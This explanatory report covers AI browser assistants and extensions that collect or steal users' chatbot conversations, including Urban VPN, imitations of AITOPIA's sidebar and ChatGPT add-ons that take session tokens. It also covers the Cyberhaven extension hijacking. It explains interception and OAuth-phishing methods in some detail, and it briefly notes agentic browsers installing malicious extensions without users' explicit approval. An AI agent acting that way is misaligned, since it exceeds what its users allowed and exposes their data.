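According to the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, several assistants infer traits such as age, gender and income and use them to personalise answers across different pages. Nearly all the support for this in the first version's results comes from cases where the researchers had stated the traits outright.

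### What the publishers declared

Vekaria and colleagues found that the Harpa extension sent complete health records, academic records and personal messages to its server. It also included the user's name and location in the instructions it gave the model. The researchers called this a clear violation of Harpa's own privacy practices. Harpa's Chrome Web Store page stated "we do not collect or sell userdata".

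Harpa replied, in Claburn's paraphrase, that its product sends information to the cloud for analysis by default, and that people who dislike this can connect it to a model on their own computer. This is a fair description of how wrappers work, but it is hard to reconcile with the sentence in the store. By saying it doesn't "collect" data, Harpa might have meant that it doesn't keep the data after answering. The audit can't show whether that is true, because it had no access to activity on the server. A user would still be unlikely to read the sentence that way, and Harpa also sent page addresses to Mixpanel, which wasn't necessary to answer anyone's question.

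Harpa's store listing also seems to have contradicted itself. Vekaria and colleagues recorded what data each of the ten publishers had declared to the store, and Harpa had declared personally identifiable information, user activity, web history and website content. This declaration disclosed more than Harpa's sales pitch did, and more than most competitors' declarations.

Only three of the ten assistants (Sider, Harpa and Wiseone) had declared that they collect website content, although reading pages is central to all ten. Merlin had declared only personally identifiable information and location, yet it sent whole pages and form entries. Perplexity had declared that it collects no data, yet it sent users' questions and the addresses of their pages to its server. Some of the gaps may exist because publishers interpreted "collection" differently. ChatGPT for Google, for instance, sent queries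 straight to ChatGPT, which its publisher may not have counted as collecting them itself.

These gaps matter for the larger surveys, which mostly count what publishers declare. Incogni, a company that helps people remove their personal data from data brokers, has published two. The first, *Ranking AI-Powered Chrome Extensions by Privacy Risk in 2025*, covered 238 extensions with more than 1,000 users each. It relied on the permissions the extensions required and the data collection their publishers disclosed. According to BetaNews' *AI-powered Chrome extensions are watching you…* (2025), 67% of the extensions collected user data, and 41% collected personally identifiable information.

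Incogni's second survey, from January 2026, covered 442 extensions in eight categories, according to Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions*. The technology site tbreak reports that 52% of the extensions collected user data, most often website content (31.4%, or about 139 extensions) and personally identifiable information (29.2%). Incogni considered programming helpers and meeting transcribers the greatest risk to privacy.

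The drop from 67% to 52% doesn't show that AI extensions became more private. The second survey covered nearly twice as many extensions, and adding many that collect little would lower the percentage even if no publisher had changed anything. Both figures could also be too low, because Incogni relied on what publishers declared. Three of the ten audited assistants declared collecting website content, but the researchers' traffic records showed that the practice was much more common.

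Ten assistants are too few to correct the results of a survey of 442, but older research had similar findings. Vekaria and colleagues cite Ling and colleagues' 2022 study *Are they toeing the line?*, which found that 92% of browser extensions collected data in ways that contradicted their own privacy policies or stated practices. For example, InserLearning gathered website content despite a claim that it collected only a user's name, email address and profile picture.

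An accurate disclosure can also describe something that users would object to. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, summarises a report by the browser security company LayerX on 82 Chrome extensions with more than 6.5 million users. The publishers disclosed in their privacy policies that they sold or shared users' data. ThaiCERT still describes the collection as secret, presumably because so few people read the policies. The list wasn't limited to AI assistants, and entertainment tools caused the most concern. But it suggests that Harpa's users might not have been much better informed if the store page had been accurate and the details had appeared only in a policy.

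### Do US health and education privacy laws apply?

Vekaria and colleagues claim that the assistants clearly violated two US laws by collecting medical and academic records. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical information, and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects students' records. These laws don't apply to everyone who handles such records, so the claim depends on whom they cover.

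CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that HIPAA's security rule covers health plans, healthcare providers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and the business associates that handle electronic health information for them. Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the site that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly aren't covered. The law firm Epstein Becker Green also says HIPAA doesn't typically apply to products offered directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT Health. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, says people often mistakenly believe that HIPAA covers all health data online.

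In the audit, a researcher opened a personal medical record and asked an assistant to summarise it. Patients may show their own records to anyone, and a friend who reads one doesn't become subject to HIPAA. An extension publisher that sells an assistant to the public appears to be in the same position as that friend. The official guidance that the paper cites as support is about tracking technologies used by organisations that HIPAA already covers, such as a hospital that puts a tracker on its own website.

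The answer could be different if a doctor or a clinic's receptionist used the same extension on a patient's file. The clinic is bound by HIPAA, and sending the file to a company it has no suitable agreement with could be a breach. The audit didn't test any extension in a clinic, but installing one on a work computer takes only a moment.

FERPA raises a similar problem. It restricts what schools and universities that receive federal education funding may disclose about their students. A lecturer who asks an assistant to summarise a whole class's grades might be making a disclosure on the university's behalf, and the university could be held responsible. A student who asks for a summary of their own grades isn't making such a disclosure.

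So the tests probably didn't show violations of either law, but the extension publishers may still have obligations under others. Epstein Becker Green points to the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, and to the commission's rule on notifying people about breaches of their health data. California's privacy law also gives residents some control over how companies collect, use and sell their health information. For Harpa, the Federal Trade Commission Act seems more relevant than HIPAA, because a violation would depend on whether the promise in the store misled users, and Harpa wouldn't have to be a healthcare company.

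## Which extensions have copied people's conversations with chatbots?

Security researchers have found several popular extensions copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. The largest, Urban VPN Proxy, had more than 6 million users on Chrome, and its publisher belongs to the same group of companies as a data broker. Other extensions imitated a known AI sidebar, added small features to ChatGPT or promised to improve people's prompts. Two established analytics companies, Similarweb and Sensor Tower, also collect conversations through their extensions, and Similarweb discloses this to its users.

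The extensions in this section copied people's conversations with another company's chatbot, usually on the chatbot's own website. Many of those people had installed the extension for a different purpose. By contrast, the assistants that Vekaria and colleagues audited mostly sent pages that the user had asked about.

### Urban VPN Proxy

Urban VPN Proxy is a free virtual private network (VPN) extension meant to hide a person's location. In December 2025, Koi Security reported that the extension was copying its users' chatbot conversations. The company had searched for extensions that could read such conversations and send them elsewhere, and had expected to find products with few users.

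Koi traced the copying to version 5.5.0, which the publisher, Urban Cyber Security, released on July 9, 2025. Earlier versions did not copy conversations. The update was silent, so people who had chosen a VPN months or years earlier received it without doing anything.

After the update, the extension inserted a script into the page whenever a user opened one of the targeted chatbots. The script intercepted traffic between the page and the chatbot company's servers, so it received each answer before the browser displayed it. The extension collected every question and answer, along with the time, identifiers for the conversation and the name of the chatbot and model. Its background worker then sent all this to Urban VPN's servers.

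The copying continued whether or not the VPN was connected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. Koi says the extension targeted ten chatbots but names eight: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. The German security company G DATA separately examined a later version. G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) lists the same eight and confirms that the copying continued with the VPN off.

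Three of the publisher's other products contained identical code: 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker. Koi added up the users of all four products on Chrome and Edge and got just over 8 million. At most that many people were exposed, since some may never have opened a chatbot in that browser.

Urban VPN advertised a feature called "AI protection", which warned people who were about to give a chatbot personal data such as an email address. Koi found that the extension copied conversations whether or not these warnings were switched on, so it could send Urban VPN the same email address it had warned someone not to share with ChatGPT.

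### What Urban VPN told its users

Urban VPN disclosed the collection, but its explanations differed from place to place. The table compares the texts that Koi examined. The wording of the consent screen comes from Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025).

| Text | When a user would see it | What it states about conversations | What it states about recipients |
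|---|---|---|---|
| Store listing | Before installing | Nothing specific in the data declaration, which covers "website content" and "web history" | Data is "not being sold to third parties, outside of the approved use cases" |
| Consent screen | During setup | The extension processes "ChatAI communication" to provide protection | Refers the user to the privacy policy |
| Privacy policy | Only if they open it | Urban VPN collects both prompts and answers | BiScience receives the data, and Urban VPN discloses prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" |

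Urban VPN disclosed the least in the text that people were most likely to read. Someone who read only the store listing would have concluded that Urban VPN didn't sell their data. The consent screen mentioned chats but gave security as the reason, and only the privacy policy mentioned marketing.

People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent screen, according to Koi. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) dates the updated privacy policy to June 25, two weeks before the update that began the copying. The publisher had evidently planned the collection and described it in the policy beforehand, but people already using the VPN had no particular reason to reread it.

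The phrase "approved use cases" is also broad. Google's store policy prohibits publishers from selling user data to data brokers, but it allows some transfers necessary for an extension's main purpose. An anonymous researcher quoted by The Hacker News accused BiScience and its partners of exploiting this exception by adding features that supposedly needed access to people's browsing history. Urban VPN's AI protection fits that description, because checking prompts for personal data gives an extension a reason to read them. This doesn't prove that the publisher created the feature as an excuse, but checking a prompt for an email address doesn't require storing the chatbot's answer on a company server.

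### Where the conversations went

Koi reports that BiScience, an Israeli-registered data broker, collects browsing histories from millions of people and ties them to lasting device identifiers. The Hacker News says it owns Urban Cyber Security, while Urban VPN's policy calls BiScience an affiliated company. According to the policy, BiScience uses the raw data to produce commercial insights, which it shares with business partners.

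Koi concludes that Urban VPN's servers received the conversations and that advertisers bought them. The researchers had direct evidence for the first claim, because they could examine the extension's code and the destinations it contacted. Their evidence for the second was mainly the privacy policy, in which Urban VPN reserved the right to pass raw conversations to BiScience. The policy doesn't establish that BiScience's customers received anyone's actual words. They may have received only statistics, such as how often people asked a chatbot about a brand of shoes.

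Urban VPN hasn't publicly resolved whether it copied people's conversations with chatbots. Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* reports that the company had not responded to a request for comment. In 2026, Tom's Guide asked the company why it collected users' information and sold it to others, and also got no reply, according to its article *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol*.

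The company's nearest thing to a defence is a statement in its privacy policy that its purpose is not to collect personal or identifiable data, and that it tries to filter such data out but cannot fully guarantee success. Conversations are difficult to filter. Software can delete a name or phone number fairly reliably, but a long message about a divorce, a rare illness and a job in a small town may identify its writer without containing either.

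Tom's Guide also found a page on Urban VPN's website for people who wanted the company to "stop selling your data anonymously to 3rd parties". This seems to contradict the declaration in the store. Urban VPN may think the declaration doesn't cover anonymised data, or that its sales are an approved use. Either way, users would have to find the page and follow its steps to opt out of sales that, according to the store listing, weren't happening.

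### The imitations of AITOPIA's sidebar

AITOPIA makes a sidebar that lets people chat with several language models beside any web page. According to its privacy policy, the company saves these chats on its own servers, as wrapper extensions ordinarily do. In December 2025, OX Security found two extensions that offered nearly the same sidebar but also copied conversations from the ChatGPT and DeepSeek websites.

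OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* identifies two extensions that copied conversations with chatbots: "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI", with more than 600,000 users, and "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more", with more than 300,000. Both had permission to read all websites. When a user was on ChatGPT or DeepSeek, the extension used that permission to read the questions and answers from the page, saved them on the user's computer and sent them to an outside server every 30 minutes.

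The extensions also recorded the address of every page the user opened. According to OX, those addresses could include search terms, a company's internal sites and session tokens. Each user had a fixed identifier, so whoever ran the server could link months of a person's browsing to their conversations.

OX found that before collecting anything, the extensions asked for consent to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". Users who agreed to that had not agreed to share whole conversations. The larger extension's privacy policy also said that its developer didn't collect personal information and that everything stayed in the browser.

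Refusing didn't provide lasting protection either. Microsoft, which had detected the extensions in more than 20,000 organisations, reported in March 2026 that users could initially turn the collection off, but later updates turned it back on. This seems worse than the misleading request, because the silent updates overrode even users who had been careful enough to refuse.

OX describes the stolen text as complete conversations, while Microsoft describes it as excerpts. G DATA's analysis of the larger extension suggests how both could be right. G DATA found that the extension waited for the chatbot to finish each answer, then saved the latest question and answer together. Each record would contain only part of a conversation, but the records would eventually add up to everything the person had discussed with the chatbot since installing the extension.

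G DATA examined the extension under a different name, Smart Sidebar: ChatGPT, Claude & DeepSeek, and reports that it has more than 400,000 users. The extension's store identifier and version number match those in OX's report, so G DATA's work confirms OX's findings but does not identify a third impostor.

Microsoft saw cases in which agentic browsers, which can carry out tasks for the user, downloaded these extensions without the user's explicit approval. Microsoft attributes this to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions. OX found that when a user uninstalled one of the extensions, it opened the store page of the other.

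### Who was behind the imitations?

OX could not identify the people behind the extensions. They had put their privacy policies on Lovable, a service that builds and hosts websites with AI, and this hid who had created the pages. OX considered the extensions modified copies of AITOPIA's product.

*AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026), by Netskope, another security company, makes the relationship with AITOPIA less clear. It reports that a later version of the smaller extension used AITOPIA's white-label kit, software that other businesses can offer under their own names. The extension's files named a business called Extchange.com as the developer, and its policy page described AITOPIA as a technology partner.

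So the resemblance may have come from a licensed kit rather than a stolen design. That wouldn't excuse copying users' conversations, which AITOPIA's own extension didn't do, and Netskope presents no evidence that AITOPIA knew about the copying. "Impostor" is still a fair description because the store listing named the publisher as DeepSeek AI, which SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* (2026) calls false.

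The motive is also uncertain. OX suggests that the data could be used for corporate espionage, identity theft or targeted phishing, or that criminals could sell it, but OX did not report finding the data for sale. The operator could also have wanted the browsing histories and conversations mainly for advertising revenue.

### Sixteen add-ons that took the login

In January 2026, LayerX, the company behind the survey of 82 data-selling extensions described earlier, reported a different kind of theft in *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions*. The extensions, 15 for Chrome and one for Edge, were small tools for ChatGPT that offered to sort chats into folders, export them, show the time of each message or download ChatGPT's voice. Nearly all of them also sent the user's ChatGPT session token to an outside server.

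The extensions got the token by running a script in the same environment as ChatGPT's own code. Content scripts normally run in a separate environment, where they can read the page but not the website's internal data. In ChatGPT's environment, the script could watch the page's requests to OpenAI and extract the token, which serves as proof of login, without exploiting a flaw in ChatGPT.

A session token exposes far more than a copied chat does. Suppose someone with 300 old conversations in their ChatGPT account installs an extension on Monday, then has five new conversations and reopens two old ones by Friday. An extension that copies chats as they are opened could collect those seven, while one that takes the session token could collect all 305.

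- An extension that copies whatever passes through the page could collect seven conversations.
- Someone with the session token could read all 305, including those from long before the extension was installed.

The token can also give access to services that the user has connected to ChatGPT. LayerX names Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, where programmers keep their code. Anyone holding the token could look for files that the user had never discussed with a chatbot. A token that had already left the computer would keep working after the user uninstalled the extension, until it expired or OpenAI cancelled it.

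Few people were affected, as LayerX's figures add up to 896 installs. Two of the extensions account for 761 of them, and two others had no users. LayerX says it published early because tools for ChatGPT were becoming popular and one successful version could have spread the theft much more widely.

LayerX concludes that the operators gained access to people's accounts. Its published evidence shows login tokens leaving the browser, but doesn't identify a particular account that someone entered. A tool that organises chats needs some access to the account, so an innocent explanation is conceivable. But adding folders and timestamps doesn't require sending login tokens to an outside server, as these add-ons did.

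### More cases in 2026

The Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain extension promised to help people write better prompts and had about 100,000 users. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported in *Chrome SecondBrain тайно похищает чаты ChatGPT и Copilot* (2026) that a researcher, Jean Marie, analyzed the extension and found that it copied every message and answer on nine AI services. It did this even for people who never used the prompt tool.

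SecondBrain gave users no way to turn off data collection. Each time the extension started, a settings file marked the user as having consented to data collection and turned data protection off. The extension encrypted conversations before sending them, but SecondBrain's own servers issued the key, so the company could read them. The company declared in the Chrome Web Store that the extension collected no user data.

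This contradiction is more direct than Urban VPN's. Urban VPN's policy disclosed the practice, and its store declaration left room for exceptions. Here, "no data collected" is hard to reconcile with a company receiving its users' conversations in a form it can decrypt. ThreatCluster's *Chrome Extension Steals AI Prompts from 100k Users Across Multiple Platforms*, a short summary of the finding, adds that the copying also occurred in a fresh browser profile without any action by the user, so an accidental setting on the researcher's computer is an unlikely explanation. However, both accounts appear to come from a single investigation.

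One of the nine services was Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies provide to their employees. Its answers can draw on an employer's emails and documents, so an employee might ask a harmless question and receive an answer containing confidential figures, which the extension would then copy.

A smaller case shows how hard it can be to judge a developer's intentions. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes ChatGPT Ad Blocker, an extension that appeared in February 2026, after OpenAI decided to show ads to free users. Its ad-blocking function was switched off, but it could copy the ChatGPT page and send it to a private channel on Discord, a messaging service. The copy left out text longer than 150 characters but kept shorter text, which would include many people's questions.

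DomainTools, a security company, concludes that the extension existed primarily to harvest data. But the messages in the channel were labelled "New Ad Report Received", and removing long passages is a strange choice for someone trying to steal conversations. The developer may have been building a way for users to report ads that the blocker had missed. If so, the design was still careless, because it sent private text to a chat channel to report an ad.

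Impostors have also used the names of AI products to collect other kinds of data. In July 2026, Tom's Guide's *A fake Perplexity AI Chrome extension was secretly tracking browser searches* reported on an extension that posed as a Perplexity product. The headline describes search tracking, which isn't evidence that someone copied chatbot conversations. The searches could still be revealing, because a person asking about a symptom may type much the same words into a search box as into a chatbot.

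### "Prompt poaching" by established companies

Secure Annex, a company that studies browser extensions, calls the use of extensions to capture chatbot conversations "prompt poaching" and says it is "growing in popularity" (quoted in ClearanceJobs, 2026). The security company Expel also uses the term, and its *On the radar* reports that it had dealt with several dozen incidents in a month.

The word "poaching" suggests theft, and The Hacker News defines the practice as stealthy. But Secure Annex also applies the term to known businesses that disclose what they do. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it identified two, with about 1.6 million users between them:

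- Similarweb, whose extension has about 1 million users, measures how much traffic websites get.
- Sensor Tower, another analytics company, owns Stayfocusd, which has about 600,000 users.

Similarweb began monitoring conversations in May 2025. On January 1, 2026, it added a pop-up with its full terms of service, which disclosed that it collected what people entered into AI tools. Its privacy policy from December 30, 2025 lists prompts, answers and attached files, including images, videos and spreadsheets. Similarweb warns in the policy, as Urban VPN does in its own, that it may collect sensitive data by accident and can't guarantee removing all personal information.

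This disclosure is far better than a false promise of anonymity, and a user who reads the pop-up can refuse and uninstall the extension. But it came at least seven months after the monitoring began, and it doesn't reach other people whose details appear in attached files, such as job applicants whose CVs a manager uploads.

Similarweb's extension obtained the conversations either by reading the page or by intercepting its traffic, as Urban VPN's extension did. It also downloaded instructions from a server for handling conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. John Tuckner of Secure Annex told The Hacker News that it was unclear whether this broke Google's single-purpose rule or its ban on code loaded from outside. A settings file that specifies where existing code should look for a chat may not count as new code under that ban.

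Because of these technical similarities, a researcher can't tell acceptable from unacceptable collection by code alone. A company that asks users clearly can use the same method as one that hides the practice in a policy. Whether the collection is acceptable depends on what users knew and could refuse, and Urban VPN and Similarweb differ on this mostly in degree. Urban VPN's users had installed a tool to avoid being watched, while Similarweb's users install one from a company that measures web traffic and might expect it to measure theirs.

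### Who buys chat data?

The buyers of browsing data are fairly well documented. *BIScience LTD*, the broker's profile on the data marketplace Datarade, lists advertising agencies and brands that want to follow their competitors' advertisements. It also lists financial institutions, which use browsing and purchase records to spot market trends and test investment ideas before companies publish their results.

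The profile describes browsing, advertising and purchase data, not conversations. No published contract or customer list shows who bought chats copied by Urban VPN, but the same customers would have reasons to want them. A brand can learn from a search for "running shoes" that someone is interested, while a conversation might also include the person's budget, their bad knee, the three models they rejected and the one the chatbot recommended. An investor might learn that thousands of people were asking how to cancel a subscription.

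Malwarebytes notes that people also give chatbots full CVs, medical symptoms, legal questions and their plans for having children. A data broker could link these details to what it already holds about a person. This would make the conversations more valuable than a browsing history but more dangerous to hold, since a leak could reveal things the person had told nobody else.

Tuckner expects more companies to realise that these insights are profitable, and predicts that marketing companies will supply ready-made collection code to extension developers who need income. Koi reports that BiScience already has such an arrangement for browsing data, providing software for outside developers to build into their extensions. A developer with a popular free tool could earn money from its users' conversations without knowing how to process or sell them.

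The trade also has critics within market research. MFour's *What AI Conversation Theft Means for Market Research* stresses that legitimate analytics companies, as well as rogue extensions, collect conversations. MFour sells market research, so it may benefit if clients distrust data from these rivals.

### Has anyone been harmed?

Researchers have shown that these extensions copied conversations, but they haven't identified a person who lost money, a job or a legal case because of it. The reports by Koi, OX and LayerX describe what someone could do with the data. Expel's incidents were detections of unwanted extensions and don't show that anyone misused the data those extensions took.

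Such a person would be hard to find even if there were many. Microsoft found that the imitations of AITOPIA's sidebar deleted their saved records after each upload, so a victim can't easily work out which conversations left the computer. Someone who gets a convincing phishing email that mentions their bank and their recent surgery can't tell whether the details came from an extension, a hacked clinic or a data broker. People also don't learn why an insurer or employer turned them down.

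The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that the copying was harmless, but it does limit what one can claim about the scale of the harm. The eight million installs don't show how many people had their identities stolen, and most of the copied text was probably never read by a person.

Many people would consider the copying itself a harm. Someone who describes a miscarriage to a chatbot loses control of that information once a broker has it, whatever the broker does next. In practice, it matters whether regulators and courts agree.

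### Removals and returns

Most of these extensions disappeared from Google's and Microsoft's stores after the reports appeared, but several came back. Urban VPN and its three sister products were gone from the Chrome Web Store by December 18, 2025. Google had removed their Featured badges the day before, which suggests that it was acting on the report, but Idan Dardikman of Koi told The Hacker News that outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had taken the extensions down or the publisher had withdrawn them. By December 23 they were gone from Microsoft's store too.

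Urban VPN was back in the Chrome Web Store within about two months. Its *Urban VPN Proxy* page there shows a version from February 12, 2026, and a Japanese page in the store shows another from April 20. The February description no longer advertised AI protection, as it had in October. The publisher still declared that it didn't sell data outside the approved uses.

It is less certain whether the returned extension copies conversations. The privacy policy that Tom's Guide read in 2026 still covered prompts and answers and named BiScience's company as a recipient, but the current software may not do everything the policy permits. G DATA's analysis doesn't resolve this, because G DATA examined version 5.10.3, which has a lower number than the February version. Sharma (2026) claimed in *Security Report*, a post on a Google forum, that Windows had flagged Urban VPN as a program that steals ChatGPT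 data. This is poor evidence, because another user replied that the identifier in the post didn't match the real extension's.

The smaller of the AITOPIA imitations left the Chrome store on January 14, 2026, and returned within two weeks. According to Netskope, it no longer copied conversations, and its privacy policy acknowledged the earlier practice. On July 31, an update made it open an advertising link whenever it updated or a user removed it. The link could earn the extension's operator a commission. The extension was still in the store on August 25, with 200,000 users.

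Unwanted advertisements are less serious than stolen conversations, but Netskope is concerned that the publisher could use the same update system to deliver something worse. People who had kept the extension through its removal were also still receiving updates from a publisher that Google had once expelled.

An extension can stay in people's browsers after a store removes it. After LayerX reported the 16 ChatGPT add-ons, Malwarebytes' *Malicious Chrome extensions can spy on your ChatGPT chats* (2026) warned that installed copies might stay active until users deleted them.

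Google has since tightened its rules. Google's *Chrome Web Store policy updates* announces stricter limits on data collection, with enforcement from August 1, 2026.

### The Avast precedent

The closest legal precedent concerns browsing histories. In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Avast of collecting people's browsing information through its extensions and antivirus software, keeping it indefinitely and selling it without adequate notice or consent. Avast had promised to protect users from tracking, but the commission alleged that it sold more than 100 other companies data that could identify those users, through its subsidiary Jumpshot.

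The final order that June required Avast to pay $16.5 million, which the FTC expected to use to compensate consumers, and restricted Avast's sale of browsing data for advertising. The law firm Hunton notes that Avast also had to delete the data it had transferred to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms Jumpshot derived from it, and notify the affected consumers. The FTC began emailing them in February 2025.

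Like Avast, Urban VPN offered protection from tracking, collected data through browser extensions, and had a related company that turned the data into commercial products. The commission's accusations against Avast were about how it collected, kept and sold the data. They didn't depend on showing that a buyer had used someone's browsing history against them. That kind of use would be just as hard to show for copied conversations.

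One difference from the Avast case is that Urban VPN could argue it gave notice, because its consent screen mentioned chats and its policy mentioned marketing. This argument looks weak for people who installed the extension before July 2025 and never saw the screen. It is stronger for those who installed it later, although the screen gave them a misleading reason for collecting their chats. The Avast case also ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the commission's accusations.

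Neither Koi nor Tom's Guide mentions a lawsuit or regulatory action against Urban VPN or BiScience over the conversations. Private lawsuits about AI and privacy are still at an early stage in the United States. Courts have ruled for both sides and have not set a clear rule, according to a review by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

*Valencia v. Invoca* is about an AI tool that allegedly recorded people's calls to a business. In November 2025, a federal court in California refused to dismiss a claim under the state's privacy law, which let the case continue without deciding whether Invoca had broken the law. People whose chatbot conversations were copied by an extension might make a similar argument, since they too were talking to one company while another listened. The extension's publisher would probably answer that these users had clicked "agree", and the court would have to decide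 what they had agreed to.

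## How does a legitimate extension become a hostile one?

A legitimate extension usually becomes hostile through an ordinary update. An attacker may steal access to the publisher's store account, buy the extension from its owner, or get the publisher's keys through compromised third-party code that its programmers use. Sometimes the publisher itself repurposes the extension, as Urban VPN's publisher did when it began copying chatbot conversations. In each case, browsers silently install the new version, which keeps the permissions users granted to the old one.

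In December 2024, researchers discovered the best-documented campaign, in which attackers had taken over about 20 Chrome extensions, including six AI assistants. The attackers wanted logins, including those for Facebook and ChatGPT, but no published finding shows that they copied anyone's conversations.

### Why one account controls every copy

A publisher uploads each new version to the store through its account. The store reviews the package, digitally signs it and publishes it. Users' browsers then install it silently.

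A valid signature shows that an extension package came through the Chrome Web Store, but not that the usual developer wrote it. Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that the store holds the signing key and automatically signs new packages, so anyone with access to the publisher's dashboard can submit one.

A publisher's account is much more valuable to an attacker than any single user's computer. If an extension has 40,000 users, one upload to its publisher's account can reach all of them, while breaking into their computers individually would take a lot of work.

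### The attack on Cyberhaven

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from misusing company data. Its Chrome extension can detect when someone tries to copy files from an important database into an insecure tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024). In December 2024, an attacker used that extension to steal data.

The attack began with an email to the extension's public support address. The sender posed as the Chrome Web Store and warned that the store would soon remove the extension for breaking its rules. On December 24, an employee clicked the link to accept the rules and arrived at a real Google page. It asked whether to give an outside application called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to the employee's Google account, and the employee approved. heise online's *Login data and chatGPT keys targeted*, which covers an analysis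 by the security company Sekoia, reports that this access included the right to "see, edit, update, or publish" extensions.

The employee's account had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but Cyberhaven (2024) reports that Google didn't ask for a second proof of identity. The attacker didn't need the employee's password, and never got it, because the approved application could publish without it. The attacker used the application to upload a copy of Cyberhaven's extension with added code, and the copy passed the store's review.

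Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, gives the times, all in UTC:

- December 25, 1:32 am: the malicious code became active.
- December 25, 11:54 pm: Cyberhaven's security team detected it. The team removed the package within 60 minutes.
- December 26, 2:50 am: the malicious code stopped being active.
- December 26, 10:09 am: Cyberhaven notified the affected customers.

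The code was active for more than 22 hours before Cyberhaven noticed it, and for almost two hours or more after the company removed the package, presumably because some browsers had not yet received the clean replacement. Only browsers that updated during the 25-hour window got the malicious version, so a laptop that stayed shut over Christmas Day might not have received it.

When a logged-in user visited Facebook, the extension copied their access token, cookies and account details, including any business and advertising accounts. It also looked for QR codes on Facebook pages, which Cyberhaven believes was meant to help the attackers get past login checks. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which Cyberhaven hired to investigate, confirmed the company's initial technical findings, according to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025).

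It isn't clear how many people received the malicious version. RH-ISAC, which shares security warnings among retail and hospitality companies, put the number at about 400,000 in *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions*. But Cyberhaven says the malicious version reached only some of its customers, so 400,000 is more likely the extension's total number of users.

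The employee might have noticed that an application for accepting a policy requested permission to publish extensions. Cyberhaven's customers had far fewer warning signs, since the malicious version was a modified copy of the real product. Employers that kept records of network traffic could find the affected computers afterwards. Carnegie Mellon University did this for the wider campaign and told the computers' owners to change their passwords. Some customers said Cyberhaven's own warning had gone to spam or to the wrong people, or had never arrived.

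### How 16 extensions became 35

Cyberhaven was one of many victims. The attackers registered a separate web address for each extension they targeted but ran many of these addresses on the same few servers. Researchers could therefore start from the address used against Cyberhaven and look for others on the same servers.

The number of extensions reported as compromised rose quickly. Security Affairs' *Hacking campaign compromised at least 16 Chrome browser extensions* gave an early figure, and by December 30 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* (2024) listed 25. SecurityWeek then reported at least 29, and The Record's *Hackers target dozens of VPN and AI extensions for Google Chrome* reported 36. The Hacker News (2024) settled on at least 35, with more than 2.6 million users. Its list has 36 entries, but two names appear twice, leaving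 34 different names, or 35 with Cyberhaven.

Part of the increase came from combining two problems. John Tuckner of Secure Annex had found related code in an extension called Reader Mode and traced it to other extensions. Some of these contained a library (ready-made code) that recorded people's browsing. Their developers had probably added it themselves to make money. TechSpot reports that Tuckner found the library in 13 extensions with a combined 1.14 million installations.

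Carnegie Mellon University's *Google Chrome Extensions Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists 20 extensions that stole logins after attackers tricked their publishers. It says the rest used the tracking library, which it calls dubious but compliant with Google's policies. The security researcher Wladimir Palant, quoted by The Hacker News, said everything pointed to Urban VPN as the library's maker.

This distinction greatly changes the count of affected users. The largest extension in the 2.6 million total was Visual Effects for Google Meet, with 900,000 users. It belonged to the tracking group, and its publisher had fixed it in January 2024, almost a year before the attack on Cyberhaven. RH-ISAC's user figures for only the 20 extensions on Carnegie Mellon's list add up to about 1.46 million, including 400,000 for Cyberhaven.

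### The AI assistants among the victims

Six of those 20 extensions were AI assistants, with about 214,000 users in total. The table combines RH-ISAC's figures with Carnegie Mellon's information on what happened to each one.

| Extension | Users | Date of the hostile version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard AI chat | 100,000 | September 5, 2024 | Left the store on October 22 |
| TinaMind | 40,000 | December 15, 2024 | Fixed on December 20 |
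| Wayin AI | 40,000 | December 19, 2024 | Fixed later |
| Search Copilot AI Assistant | 20,000 | July 17, 2024 | Left the store without a fix |
| GPT 4 Summary with OpenAI | 10,000 | May 31, 2024 | Left the store on September 29 |
| AI Assistant – ChatGPT and Gemini | 4,000 | May 31, 2024 | Left the store on October 25 |

Four of the six extensions had hostile versions months before the email to Cyberhaven, and three of those four were no longer in the store by the end of October. So the campaign was well under way by Christmas, although few people outside it seem to have recognised the pattern.

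The audit by Vekaria and colleagues found that TinaMind captured mainly the visible part of each page. That would not have protected its users during those five days in December, because an attacker's code could collect anything the extension's permissions allowed, not just what the developer normally chose to read.

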